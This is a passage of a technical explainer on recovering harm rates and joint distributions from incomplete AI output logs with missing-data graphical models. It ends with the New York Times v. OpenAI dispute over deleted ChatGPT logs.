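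All these examples start without completely hidden variables, but *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (Tian, 2016) allows them from the start. If a hidden feature affects both a property and the recording of some other property, the target law and the recording process no longer separate cleanly, and estimating the recording probabilities one by one isn't enough. Tian's algorithm splits the distribution into factors, one for each group of variables that share hidden causes. It recovers the factors it can, divides them out, and tries again with what remains.

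One of Tian's examples contains the chain X₁ → R₂ → R₁ plus an extra arrow, X₂ → R₁. In the complaints-desk story, the extra arrow would mean that reviewers also pay attention to whether the prompt was malicious. The harm rate is still recoverable, by the same calculation that gave 0.5%, but only because Tian's graph assumes that X₁ and X₂ are unrelated. That assumption fails in the story, because malicious prompts lead to harmful outputs more often than other prompts do. Guo and Nabi make no assumption about how the true values are related, and they find that the extra arrow then prevents recovery of the target law.

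### The odds-ratio construction

Fixing also fails on some graphs whose target law is recoverable. *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser, 2020) gives an example about a city's health records. The properties are whether a patient smokes (X₁), how much tar is in their lungs (X₂) and whether they have bronchitis (X₃). Smokers are more likely to get tests for tar and bronchitis. A bronchitis test makes a tar test more likely, and a tar test makes a doctor more likely to ask about smoking. Doctors are also more likely to ask if the patient has bronchitis. The arrows into the indicators are therefore X₁ → R₂, X₁ → R₃, X₃ → R₁ and R₃ → R₂ → R₁.

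The analyst wants to find how often smokers get a bronchitis test, P(R₃ = 1 | X₁). The records include a patient's smoking status only when R₁ = 1, which is more likely if the patient had a bronchitis test. Fixing R₁ would remove this influence, but it requires the probability that R₁ = 1. That probability depends on whether the patient has bronchitis, which is recorded only for patients who took the test. After fixing R₁, the analyst therefore has only tested patients left.

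The analyst can still learn two probabilities. R₃ affects R₁ only through R₂, so comparing patients with the same value of R₂ closes that path. The patients whose smoking status is on record therefore give the correct value of P(R₃ = 1 | X₁, R₂). Fixing R₁ leaves only patients with a bronchitis test, but they are enough to find P(R₂ = 1 | X₁, R₃ = 1).

Together, these probabilities determine everything else. Suppose that 80% of smokers with a bronchitis test also had a tar test. Suppose also that two-thirds of smokers with a tar test had a bronchitis test, but only a quarter of those without one did. Start with 40 smokers who had both tests:

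| | Bronchitis test | No bronchitis test |
|---|---|---|
| **Tar test** | 40 | 20 |
| **No tar test** | 10 | 30 |

The 40 smokers with both tests are 80% of those with a bronchitis test, so 10 had only a bronchitis test. The same 40 are two-thirds of those with a tar test, so 20 had only a tar test. The 10 with only a bronchitis test must be a quarter of those without a tar test, so another 30 had neither. The total is 100 smokers, of whom 50 had a bronchitis test, so P(R₃ = 1 | X₁) is 50% for smokers.

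The method takes its name from the odds ratio of the table, which is (40 × 30)/(20 × 10) = 6. The general formula for two indicators is

P(R₂, R₃ | X₁) = P(R₂ | R₃ = 1, X₁) × P(R₃ | R₂ = 1, X₁) × OR(R₂, R₃ | X₁) / Z

where OR is 6 when both indicators are 0 and 1 otherwise, and Z makes the four probabilities add up to 1. With more indicators, the formula multiplies together each indicator's probability when all the others equal 1, and a series of odds ratios.

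The construction still works if a high tar level makes doctors more likely to order a bronchitis test (X₂ → R₃), even though the tar level is often missing. The odds ratio does not depend on the tar level, because it is the same whichever indicator one starts from, and R₂ does not depend on the tar level once X₁ and R₃ are held constant. The construction also works if a hidden genetic trait influences both smoking and bronchitis, or if a patient's occupation influences both the tar in their lungs and whether they get a bronchitis test.

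However, it fails on the Finnish survey because it requires the effect of a student's loans on the chance of answering the work question when the student has skipped the loan question, and no data show this. Fixing does not require that probability, so each technique succeeds on a graph where the other fails.

### An algorithm that keeps track of the selection

Bhattacharya and colleagues proved that their manipulations work when a suitable order exists, but gave no efficient way to find one. Guo and Nabi gave an efficient algorithm for graphs in which no hidden variable links the indicators. It starts with the indicators that influence no others and works backwards.

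For each indicator, the algorithm checks whether any downstream indicator is *problematic*, meaning that it must equal 1 for the analyst to see one of the current indicator's parents. In the complaints-desk chain, R₁ is problematic for R₂. If no downstream indicator is problematic, the analyst can estimate the current indicator's recording probability directly. Otherwise, the algorithm lists the downstream indicators that the analyst could fix. It leaves out any whose probability depends on the property that the current indicator records, because fixing those would remove the rows where the current indicator equals 0. It arranges the rest in a tree, where each branch shows what the analyst must fix beforehand.

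The main innovation is Guo and Nabi's *selection propagation rule* for how restrictions carry over from one fixing to the next. Suppose the analyst fixes R₁ to learn the probability for R₂, and this leaves only rows where R₄ = 1. The restriction carries over to a later fixing of R₂ only if R₄ is a parent of R₂. If R₄ is not a parent, the probability for R₂ is the same whether R₄ is 0 or 1, so the analyst can apply it to all rows. If R₄ is a parent, the analyst knows the probability only for R₄ = 1. Fixing R₂ then removes the rows where R₄ = 0, and the analyst can't use the result to study R₄. In symbols, if S₁ is the set of indicators that fixing R₁ restricts to 1, the part that carries over is S₁ ∩ parents(R₂).

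The algorithm begins with as many fixings as it can, then prunes those that prevent it from finding a probability it needs later. In one example, fixing R₁ is enough to find the probability for R₃. Fixing R₂ as well gives the same probability but restricts the data to R₄ = 1, which later makes it impossible to find the probability for R₄. Pruning the unnecessary fixing of R₂ solves the problem. If pruning can't help, the algorithm returns the recording probability it could not find.

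This report is useful because some questions can be answered with only a few of the probabilities. Guo and Nabi give a graph whose target law their algorithm can't recover, but finding the mean of one variable in it requires only that variable's own recording probability. A harm rate is also the mean of one variable. In the complaints-desk chain, estimating it required only the probability for R₁, so the estimate could use all 141,575 verdicts, not just the 101,750 complete rows.

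### Weighting estimators and simulations

To get estimates from the algorithm, Guo and Nabi fit a statistical model for each recording probability, in the algorithm's order. If finding a probability requires fixing other indicators first, they weight each row by one divided by the probabilities already estimated for those indicators. In the chain, a judged output has a weight of 2 if its prompt was saved and 20 if it wasn't. The weighted share of harmful outputs that have a saved prompt is (2,250 × 2)/(2,250 × 2 + 25 × 20), or 90%.

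An error in one model therefore affects every later estimate that uses its weights. The standard errors account for the weights being estimated, but they are valid only if all the models are correct. Analysts can use more flexible machine-learning models and measure the uncertainty by resampling, although Guo and Nabi do not prove that this works. Their free R package, flexMissing, carries out the whole procedure.

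They compared the method with three common alternatives on simulated data. One uses only the complete rows. The other two, MICE and Amelia, fill in missing values from statistical models of the recorded ones. In one test, the researchers estimated a regression coefficient whose true value was zero. They repeated this 500 times for each setting and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value. With 8,000 records and data missing not at random, the results were:

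| Method | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Nabi's weighting | 93.8% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Complete rows only | 72.6% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| MICE | 6.2% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Amelia | 0.8% | 21.0% | 65.8% |

MICE and Amelia, the two methods that fill in missing values, did worse with more data because their intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With 500 records and three variables, MICE's intervals contained the true value 75.2% of the time and Amelia's did 80.2% of the time.

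Using only the complete rows to estimate the regression coefficient worked well for the two larger graphs, where it was also slightly more precise than weighting. But estimates of a mean from the complete rows were biased for all four graphs in the study, including one where the data were missing at random. Only weighting was accurate for the three graphs with data missing not at random.

The simulations generated data from the same graphs that the method used, so they test the method only when the graph is correct. In the Finnish survey, a real application, the estimates closely matched those that other researchers had obtained by maximum likelihood. But both analyses used the same graph, so their agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct.

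The target law is recoverable if the algorithm finds all the recording probabilities, but it may also be recoverable when the algorithm fails. Guo and Nabi give an example in which the algorithm fails and the odds-ratio construction succeeds. Combining the two approaches into one procedure that never misses a recoverable target law is an open problem. If the algorithm fails, an analyst should therefore try the odds-ratio construction before concluding that the target law can't be recovered from the log.

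## Which recording structures make recovery impossible?

When an analyst can't find a way to recover a quantity, the log may make recovery impossible, or the analyst may have missed a method that works. A pair like World A and World B proves that recovery is impossible for one graph. For the full law, which covers the recording indicators as well as the true values, researchers have turned such proofs into a test that requires only looking at the graph. As before, X₁ is the harm verdict on an output, X₂ is 1 if the prompt was malicious, and R₁ and R₂ are their recording indicators.

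### Self-censoring and colluders

The test looks for two structures:

- *Self-censoring*, Xᵢ → Rᵢ: a variable directly influences its own recording indicator.
- A *colluder*, Xⱼ → Rᵢ ← Rⱼ: a variable and its own indicator both directly influence the indicator of another variable.

Bhattacharya and colleagues proved in 2019 that a self-censoring arrow or a colluder makes the full law unrecoverable. In 2020, Nabi and colleagues proved that the full law is recoverable whenever the graph has neither structure, provided that it has no hidden variables and positivity holds. Positivity here means that, for every kind of output, every combination of recorded and missing values has some chance of occurring, whereas recovering the target law requires this only of the combination with nothing missing.

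The test is *sound*, meaning that every graph that passes has a recoverable full law. It is also *complete*, meaning that if a graph fails, no formula can recover the full law for every distribution that fits the graph.

The test is sound because, in any graph that passes, each variable is independent of its own indicator given everything else. Under this no-self-censoring assumption, the odds-ratio construction recovers the whole recording process. A colluder breaks the independence because it makes Rᵢ a collider between Xⱼ and Rⱼ, so conditioning on Rᵢ can make them dependent.

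The example of World A and World B showed why self-censoring makes recovery impossible. A colluder can arise when a company has 1,000,000 prompts and judges a random half for malice. Suppose output reviewers pay more attention to malicious prompts and work faster when a prompt already has a verdict. Whether an output gets a verdict then depends on both the prompt's malice and whether the prompt was judged, which is the colluder X₂ → R₁ ← R₂. Recovering the full law requires knowing the chance that an output gets a verdict when its prompt is malicious but unjudged. Nobody can see which unjudged prompts are malicious, so the logs don't reveal that chance.

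Suppose that 10% of the judged prompts are malicious, so about 50,000 of the 500,000 unjudged prompts are too. Suppose also that reviewers judged 60,000 of the outputs for the unjudged prompts. They may have judged 12% of all 500,000 outputs regardless of the prompt, or 30% of those with malicious prompts and 10% of the rest. Both add up to 60,000. If malicious prompts lead to harm no more often than other prompts, the two cases produce identical logs.

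In *Full Law Identification under Missing Data with Categorical Variables*, Tikka and Karvanen (2024) point out that the original proof depends on that last condition. In a real log, malicious prompts probably do lead to harm more often. If 20% of them do, compared with 1% of other prompts, reviewers who judged 12% of all outputs regardless of prompt would find 1,740 harmful ones, and reviewers who favoured malicious prompts would find 3,450. The analyst can then tell the two cases apart, because the counts of harmful and harmless verdicts give two equations for the two unknown review rates.

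A colluder does not always prevent recovery when the verdicts are yes-or-no. The completeness theorem still holds, because it concerns formulas that work for every distribution that fits the graph. Tikka and Karvanen prove that the full law is recoverable from such a log exactly when the equations for the unknown rates have a single solution. If reviewers sorted prompts into three grades instead of two, there would be three unknown rates but still only two equations, and recovery would fail.

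### Hidden features of the text

Often some feature of the text affects both harm and recording, while harm has no direct effect on recording. Suppose outputs framed as fiction are harmful more often than others, the filter stores a smaller share of them, and nobody records the framing. The graph then contains X₁ ↔ R₁.

Nabi and colleagues show that this also prevents recovery. Describing how harm and recording go together takes three numbers, since there are four combinations and their shares add up to 1. The log supplies only two, the share of outputs recorded as harmful and the share recorded as harmless. A hidden feature, such as a classifier score that the operator throws away, could produce World A or World B even if recording does not depend directly on harm, so the analyst is left with the same worst-case bounds as under self-censoring.

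When there are hidden causes, the general rule depends on *colluding paths*, which connect a variable to its own indicator and have two arrowheads meeting at every node in between. Self-censoring arrows and colluders are the simplest examples. Nabi and colleagues prove that, under positivity, the full law is recoverable exactly when the graph has no colluding path. They show by counting parameters that, with yes-or-no variables, a colluding path of any length gives the full law at least one more free parameter than the log can determine.

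Some colluding paths are easy to miss. In the two-verdict log, an abuse monitor chose outputs for review based on whether the prompt was malicious, and a complaints desk chose prompts for review based on whether the output was harmful. If staff shortages sometimes slow both teams at once, the graph gains the edge R₁ ↔ R₂, which creates the colluding path X₁ → R₂ ↔ R₁. The harm rate also becomes unrecoverable, because the analyst can no longer treat the two reviews as independent and multiply their probabilities. If the company records when the shortages happened, the analyst can do the original calculation separately for normal and short-staffed periods.

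Other hidden causes do not prevent recovery. For example, an unrecorded topic may make both malicious prompts and harmful outputs more common. This relates X₁ to X₂ but creates no colluding path in the two-verdict log.

### Full law, target law and harm rate

Anyone who can recover the full law can also recover the target law, and from that the harm rate. Neither step works in reverse, so the harm rate may still be recoverable when a graph fails the test.

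The Finnish student survey, for example, has a colluder, but its target law is recoverable. The same is true of the graph from Bhattacharya and colleagues in which the analyst had to hide one variable and fix two indicators in parallel. If we read that graph as a log, reviewers judge prompts (R₂) more often when the output is harmful (X₁), when the account is abusive (X₃) and when the output already has a verdict (R₁), so X₁ and R₁ form a colluder at R₂. We can't learn in general how harm affects the review of prompts when the output has no verdict. But the target law requires only the chance of a prompt review when the output does have a verdict, which we can work out from the log.

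This difference affects which methods an analyst can use. *Monotone Missing Data* explains that imputation fills in missing values by drawing from distributions that may be unrecoverable if the full law is unrecoverable. Weighting the complete rows requires only the probability that nothing is missing, so in a log with a colluder it may give the right answer when imputation does not. *Multiple Imputation Guided by Full Law and Target Law Identifiability* (2024) studies imputation in light of whether the full law and the target law can be recovered.

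The harm rate can be recoverable even when the target law is not. For example, in the complaints-desk chain, X₁ → R₂ → R₁, harm affects whether the desk saves the prompt, and saving the prompt makes an output verdict more likely. If users also delete malicious prompts before the desk can save them, this adds X₂ → R₂, so whether the prompt verdict is recorded depends on the verdict itself.

Suppose the counts in the log are the same as before. Reviewers still choose outputs based only on whether the prompt was saved, so the earlier calculation still gives a harm rate of 0.5%. However, the share of all prompts that are malicious could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80.4%, because about 7,580 of the 203,500 saved prompts are malicious and any number of the 796,500 missing ones could be too.

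### One extra arrow in the two-verdict log

The harm rate was recoverable from the two-verdict log, whose graph contained X₂ → R₁ and X₁ → R₂. Suppose output reviewers now find it easier to reach a verdict when the prompt is on file, which adds the arrow R₂ → R₁. Guo and Nabi use this graph as an example of selection bias that an analyst can't avoid.

The difficulty is finding P(R₂=1 | X₁), the chance that the complaints desk saves a prompt given whether the output is harmful. The log records harm only for judged outputs, and these have saved prompts more often than other outputs with the same value of X₁. The usual remedy is to fix R₁ at 1 by dividing by P(R₁=1 | X₂, R₂), the chance that an output is judged given its prompt and whether the prompt was saved. But the log records X₂ only where R₂ = 1, so the division works only for outputs with saved prompts, and these contain no information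 about how often the desk fails to save one.

Guo and Nabi's example concerns the target law. The harm rate alone is also unrecoverable, as two possible worlds with 1,000,000 outputs show:

| | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Chance of saving the prompt, harmful output | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of saving the prompt, harmless output | 20% | 20.05% |
| Chance of an output verdict, prompt saved and malicious | 80% | 80% |
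| Chance of an output verdict, prompt saved and not malicious | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an output verdict, prompt not saved and malicious | 40% | 5.48% |
| Chance of an output verdict, prompt not saved and not malicious | 5% | 5.58% |
| Harmful outputs with both verdicts | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Harmful outputs with only an output verdict | 165 | 165 |
| Outputs with neither verdict | 752,055 | 752,055 |
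| **Harm rate** | **0.5%** | **0.75%** |

All the other counts match, though some percentages for World D are rounded. In both worlds, 80% of harmful outputs come from malicious prompts. World D is plausible because when the prompt is missing, reviewers may have little idea whether it was malicious, so they choose outputs almost blindly. The verdicts here are yes-or-no and strongly related, which made the full law recoverable in Tikka and Karvanen's example but does not make the harm rate recoverable here.

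The same log is consistent with any harm rate from about 0.47% to 1.88%, depending on the unknown probabilities. This range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds of 0.31% and 93.4%, so the graph still helps. But a regulator with a limit of 1% could not tell whether the model complied.

In this pipeline, whether the team judges an output depends on both how malicious the prompt is and whether the prompt was saved. The company could make the original formula work again by ensuring that saving a prompt does not make reviewers more likely to pick its output or to finish judging it.

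Alternatively, when a prompt is missing, the company could choose outputs for review at a fixed rate, regardless of the prompt. If it had done so in the log above, the rate would be 5.58%, because 44,445 of the 796,500 outputs without a saved prompt have a verdict. The 165 harmful ones would then represent about 2,957 harmful outputs. Adding the 4,500 harmful outputs with saved prompts, which the analyst can calculate in either world, gives a harm rate of 0.746%. The analyst would need to know that the company had followed this rule, because the log fits World C just as well.

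### When missing records come in stages

If reviewers judge an output only after its prompt has been judged, records go missing in stages, which statisticians call *monotone missingness*. This pattern violates positivity, so the 2020 theorem no longer applies. *Monotone Missing Data* shows that it can make recovery either easier or harder.

In the example where the company judged a random half of its prompts, the full law is recoverable if reviewers never judge outputs whose prompts are unjudged. The colluder was a problem only because we didn't know how reviewers treated those outputs. The paper's own example is a fitness programme that admits only people who have taken an initial test. Their result may affect whether they complete the programme and take the final test, but nobody takes the final test without the initial one.

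An analyst can create this pattern on purpose by deleting the verdict on any output whose prompt has no verdict. Imputation then becomes suitable again for estimating the target law. Discarding these verdicts helps because using them would require a distribution that cannot be recovered.

Recording in stages does hinder recovery in the complaints-desk chain, X₁ → R₂ → R₁. Suppose reviewers used to judge 5% of outputs without a saved prompt and now judge none. The log loses the 25 harmful records that represented 500 harmful outputs, and the analyst has no verdicts on the 796,500 outputs without a saved prompt. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0.45% to 80.1%. This resembles the effect of a hard threshold, except that here harm itself influences which outputs are never judged.

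*Monotone Missing Data* calls such a chain a *self-censoring path* and proves that the variable at its start cannot be recovered when each stage requires the one before. An analyst who checked only for self-censoring arrows and colluders would find neither and might wrongly conclude that the log was safe to use.

The paper illustrates this with a study in which researchers send elderly people a questionnaire about hobbies and then test the cognitive abilities of those who return it. Poor cognitive ability may stop people from returning the questionnaire and therefore from being tested. In a numerical example with the same structure, two models produce identical records, but the share of people with a given test result is 40% in one and 60% in the other.

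*Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (Phung, Reese and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the full law of some graphs even when certain combinations never appear. In simulations, its imputation method was less biased than MICE when data were missing not at random. Whether the method works depends on which combinations remain. In the complaints-desk chain, recovery required the outputs that reviewers judged without a prompt.

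*Monotone Missing Data* also conjectures that self-censoring paths are the only new obstacle that stages create. It further conjectures that stages can make an unrecoverable full law recoverable, but never an unrecoverable target law.

### The missing test for the target law

In 2020, Nabi and colleagues left a complete test of whether the target law can be recovered to future work, and *Monotone Missing Data* reported in November 2024 that there still wasn't one. Guo and Nabi's algorithm, from February 2026, does not provide one either. An analyst who wants only the harm rate can look for a formula, as in the complaints-desk chain, or try to construct two worlds with the same log but different harm rates, as with World C and World D. If both attempts fail, it remains unknown whether the harm rate can be recovered for that graph.

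The table shows whether recovery is possible for each log in this section. "No" means that the graph and the log allow more than one answer. For each row, we assume that there are no other links between the true values and recording, and that positivity holds unless the row mentions stages.

| How the log works | Links to recording | Full law | Target law | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm affects its own recording | X₁ → R₁ | No | No | No |
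| An unstored feature of the text affects both harm and its recording | X₁ ↔ R₁ | No | No | No |
| Malice affects output review, and harm affects prompt review | X₂ → R₁, X₁ → R₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same two teams, but saved prompts make output verdicts likelier | X₂ → R₁, X₁ → R₂, R₂ → R₁ | No | No | No |
| Same two teams, with unrecorded staff shortages | X₂ → R₁, X₁ → R₂, R₁ ↔ R₂ | No | No | No |
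| Harm affects prompt saving, which affects output review | X₁ → R₂ → R₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same chain, but users also delete malicious prompts | X₁ → R₂ → R₁, X₂ → R₂ | No | No | Yes |
| Same chain in stages: no output verdict without a saved prompt | X₁ → R₂ → R₁ | No | No | No |
| Random prompt review; malice and prompt verdicts affect output review | X₂ → R₁ ← R₂ | Not in general, but yes for related yes-or-no verdicts | Yes | Yes |
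| Same random prompt review in stages: no output verdict without a prompt verdict | X₂ → R₁ ← R₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three verdicts with a colluder, from Bhattacharya and colleagues | X₂ → R₁; X₁, X₃, R₁ → R₂; X₂, R₁ → R₃ | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

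## How can anyone tell whether the assumed graph is right?

Every "yes" and "no" in the table above assumes that the graph is correct. If an analyst leaves out an arrow that belongs in the graph, the formula still gives a harm rate, and nothing about the number shows that it is wrong. The analyst can check some missing arrows against the log. For others, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the logging code, knowledge of how users behave, or a second log collected differently.

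### Claims that a log can refute

In 2003, Paul Allison wrote that there was "no empirical way to discriminate one nonignorable model from another", where "nonignorable" means roughly the same as missing not at random. Mohan and Pearl quote this and show that it is too pessimistic. A graph implies that certain things are unrelated, and an analyst can test such a claim if the comparison needs only values that are on record. They list three kinds of testable claim:

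- Two properties are unrelated. The analyst compares them in the rows that have both.
- A property is unrelated to the recording of a different property. For example, judged outputs should be harmful equally often whether or not their prompts have a verdict.
- The recording of one property is unrelated to the recording of another.

Any of these claims may hold only when other variables are held constant, as long as those are on record too.

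The assumption that gaps in the two-verdict log are random fails such a test. If it were true, harm would be equally common among judged outputs with and without a prompt verdict, but 297 of the 2,511 with one are harmful (11.8%), compared with 33 of the 8,889 without one (0.4%). Similarly, malicious prompts make up 21.7% of judged prompts whose outputs have a verdict and 0.8% of those whose outputs don't. When a test fails, Mohan and Pearl advise considering adding an arrow between the property and the indicator involved. Here that gives X₁ → R₂ and X₂ → R₁, which is the correct graph.

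A failed test does not prove that those are the right arrows, because malicious prompts and harmful outputs are correlated. If users deleted malicious prompts, for instance, harm would also be related to whether the prompt was on file. In a rival graph, each property affects only its own recording, X₁ → R₁ and X₂ → R₂. Among outputs whose prompts are on file and not malicious, reviewers judged 1,967 and left 17,703 unjudged, about nine for each one judged. Nearly all of the judged ones are harmless. If judging depended only on harm, harmless outputs with malicious prompts would go unjudged just as often, so the 256 that were judged would imply about 2,300 unjudged ones. The log has only 136 unjudged outputs with malicious prompts, so the rival graph is wrong. Assuming that most of the 17,703 were harmful would make the mismatch worse. The two graphs can therefore be distinguished using the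 log, even though data are missing not at random under both.

### Claims that no log can refute

Mohan and Pearl also prove that the claim that a variable is unrelated to whether it was recorded can never be tested on its own, even with other variables held constant. The method for stored scores relies on such a claim. It assumes that among outputs with the same score, those the log kept and those it dropped are harmful equally often. Testing this assumption would require verdicts on the dropped outputs.

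Mohan and Pearl warn that "not all that looks testable is testable". For example, the test can't reveal a wrong graph if the missing verdicts are filled in first. In the low band, 0.2% of the kept outputs were harmful, so filling in the verdicts would mean marking 0.2% of the dropped outputs as harmful too. The dropped and kept outputs would then match, whatever had really happened.

An analyst can test whether data are missing at random only if at least two variables have missing values. In the log with stored scores, only the harm verdict does. The analyst can still test the stronger assumption that values are missing completely at random, and it fails in this log because the filter kept a far larger share of the high-scoring outputs.

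### Two graphs for the same log

Mohan and Pearl give two graphs that no one can distinguish from data, although they require different calculations. Each has one partly recorded variable, for example the harm verdict Y in a filtered log, and one that is always recorded, for example the classifier's score S. Harm and recording are independent in one graph once the score is held constant, while in the other they are independent without holding anything constant.

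The log with three score bands is consistent with two different graphs. In the one we assumed earlier, the filter chose outputs by their score. In the other, some customers had turned on a strict mode, which made the classifier give higher scores and made the system keep all of those customers' outputs. Nobody recorded which customers had done so, strict mode was unrelated to harm, and the system ignored the score when deciding what to keep.

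| | The score decides what is kept | Strict mode decides what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Y → S → R | Y → S ← strict mode → R |
| Correct calculation | Weight each band's harmful share by the size of the band | Take the harmful share of the whole log |
| Harm rate | 0.444% | 15% |
| Harmful outputs in the low band | About 1,790 | Anywhere from about 52,500 to 148,500 |

In the strict-mode story, logged outputs are harmful as often as outputs overall, so the raw 15% is right and weighting by score makes the estimate far too low. But the analyst can't recover how harm divides among the score bands, because strict mode affects both the score and whether an output is recorded.

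Mohan and Pearl conclude that no algorithm can decide from data alone whether a quantity is recoverable, and that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case where one exists. Any software designed to correct a filtered log automatically therefore relies on an assumption about the filter. In this example, an engineer could find out whether the assumed graph is right by reading the filter's code.

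### A check on the two-verdict log

None of the three kinds of testable claim applies to the correct two-verdict graph, but there is still one way to test it. If the graph is right, Mohan and Pearl's formula for it implies that the weighted complete rows must add up to the known total of 100,000 outputs, apart from chance variation. The weights are calculated without using that total, so the sum can test the graph.

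Counting shows why there is exactly one such check. The log has nine kinds of row: four with both verdicts, two with only an output verdict, two with only a prompt verdict, and one with neither. Their shares add up to 1, so only eight of them can vary freely. The model has seven parameters, three for how harm and malice combine and four for the recording probabilities, which leaves one number to test the model.

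The table shows what happens when something goes wrong in the logging system. The true harm rate is 0.5% in every row.

| What happens | Total after weighting | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The graph is right | 100,000 | 0.50% |
| Output reviewers also judge half of the prompts that the complaints desk did not send | 41,090 | 0.40% |
| Lawyers withhold half of the verdicts that find harm | 100,623 | 0.32% |
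| Users delete 200 harmful chats before either team sees them | 99,800 | 0.30% |

Chance alone would move the total by about 1,900 either way. An analyst would notice at once that the two reviews were not independent, but would have no reason to suspect the lawyers or the users, whose actions cause larger errors in the harm rate. With 100 times as many outputs, the total should be 10 million, give or take about 19,000. An analyst would then notice the lawyers' effect, which would make the total about 62,000 too high, but the deletions would make it only 20,000 too low, which could easily be chance.

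The check would miss some errors however large the log was. The analyst inferred that 17 of the 70,761 outputs with neither verdict were harmful. If 1,000 of them were actually harmful, the log would be the same and the total would still be exactly 100,000, but the harm rate would be 1.48%.

### Learning the graph from incomplete data

Statisticians have tested for simpler patterns of missing data for decades. Mohan and Pearl cite Roderick Little's 1988 test for data missing completely at random, and 2006 work by Potthoff and colleagues that showed how to test whether data are missing at random in the variable-based sense. Rubin's original, event-based definition of missing at random cannot be tested.

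A more ambitious approach is to infer the graph with a causal discovery algorithm, which usually looks for patterns of independence in complete data. If an analyst discards incomplete rows, the algorithm may find links that don't exist, for the same reason that harm and slowness looked related in a log that kept only harmful or slow outputs. Since 2017, researchers have adapted several of these algorithms to handle missing data.

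*Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* proves that an analyst can learn the graph of the true values from incomplete data if complete data would have been enough to learn it, no recording indicator influences another, no variable directly influences its own recording, and there are no hidden common causes. Learning what influences each recording indicator takes a further assumption. The analyst can assume either that any independence between a recording indicator and something else in the data reflects the graph and is not a coincidence, or that each recording probability follows a standard formula, such as a logistic regression. With a logistic regression and unlimited data, a variable influences recording exactly when its coefficient is not zero.

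These methods could help an analyst who knows that the output and prompt reviews are separate but doesn't know what each team responds to. They help much less with the most worrying arrow, from harm to whether it is recorded, because they assume that arrow is absent. If lawyers were withholding verdicts that find harm, the program would still produce a graph, but it would not show the lawyers' influence.

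### Logging code and users' choices

Some arrows in the graph represent rules written into software. A system may keep every output that scores above 0.9, store one in a hundred at random, or erase everything after 30 days. An engineer can read such a rule in the code and check it by sending test outputs through the system. Simon Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, notes that OpenAI used to keep outputs served through its programming interface (API) for 30 days. If a deletion rule like this has no exceptions, whether an output caused harm does not affect when it is deleted.

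Other arrows depend on what people choose to do. The code shows that a chat disappears when its user presses "delete", but not whether a harmful answer makes the user more likely to press it. It also doesn't show whether an answer's harmfulness affects users' decisions to report it or reviewers' decisions to pick it when skimming cases.

In many systems, both code and users' choices affect what gets recorded. OpenAI's 30-day rule also covered temporary chats, and the code treated all of them alike. But each user had chosen to make the chat temporary, perhaps because the subject was sensitive. The graph needs an arrow from "temporary" to the recording indicator because of the code, and may also need one from the chat's content to "temporary" because of the user's choice. An engineer who checked only the retention rule would wrongly conclude that content had no influence on what the log kept.

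### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers have since brought similar cases. One question in these cases is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles. Answering it again requires estimating the rate of a rare kind of output from an incomplete log.

The publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting relevant chats. In *Order*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) directed the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would be similar.

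Three days later, in a second *Order* (2025), Wang pointed out that this argument implied "no material difference" between the deleted and retained logs, in which case deletion would not affect a representative sample. The judge repeated a hypothetical from a January hearing, in which a user gets around the *Times*'s paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete all their searches. In a graph, this is the arrow Y → R, because the chat's content causes its deletion. OpenAI had not answered the point. Wang told both sides to be ready to discuss how deletion affected sampling, and encouraged them to suggest a way to test whether logs marked for deletion differed materially from the rest.

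Even a few deleted conversations can matter a great deal when the outputs being counted are rare, although OpenAI had also stressed how few it had deleted. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' expert that between 0.001% and 0.006% of outputs in a planned sample of 20 million conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. Suppose the true number is 600, and users had deleted 200,000 chats for every 20 million OpenAI kept. If just 0.3% of the deleted chats were relevant, that would add another 600, and the overall rate would be almost twice the rate in the sample.

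Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that an order of 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to preserve deleted chats as of 26 September, with exceptions for certain accounts. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those logs are unusually valuable evidence because they contain chats that would normally have been erased. Judging a random sample of them would test the assumption directly for the four and a half months the duty lasted, although users who had heard about the order may have behaved differently from usual.

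The sample of 20 million logs became the main evidence. The publishers had asked for 120 million logs covering two years but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI then proposed handing over only those that matched keyword searches, but Wang ordered it to produce all of them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, and OpenAI confirms in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

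MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* describes the publishers' allegation that the 20 million logs are not the ones they selected. They say OpenAI replaced millions of the chosen conversations with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals. Replacing a deleted chat with a surviving one assumes that the two are alike, which is the point in dispute. The publishers also allege that OpenAI blacked out links to their websites and requests for their content. If so, the features that made a chat relevant also made it harder to recognize as relevant, which is another form of the arrow Y → R.

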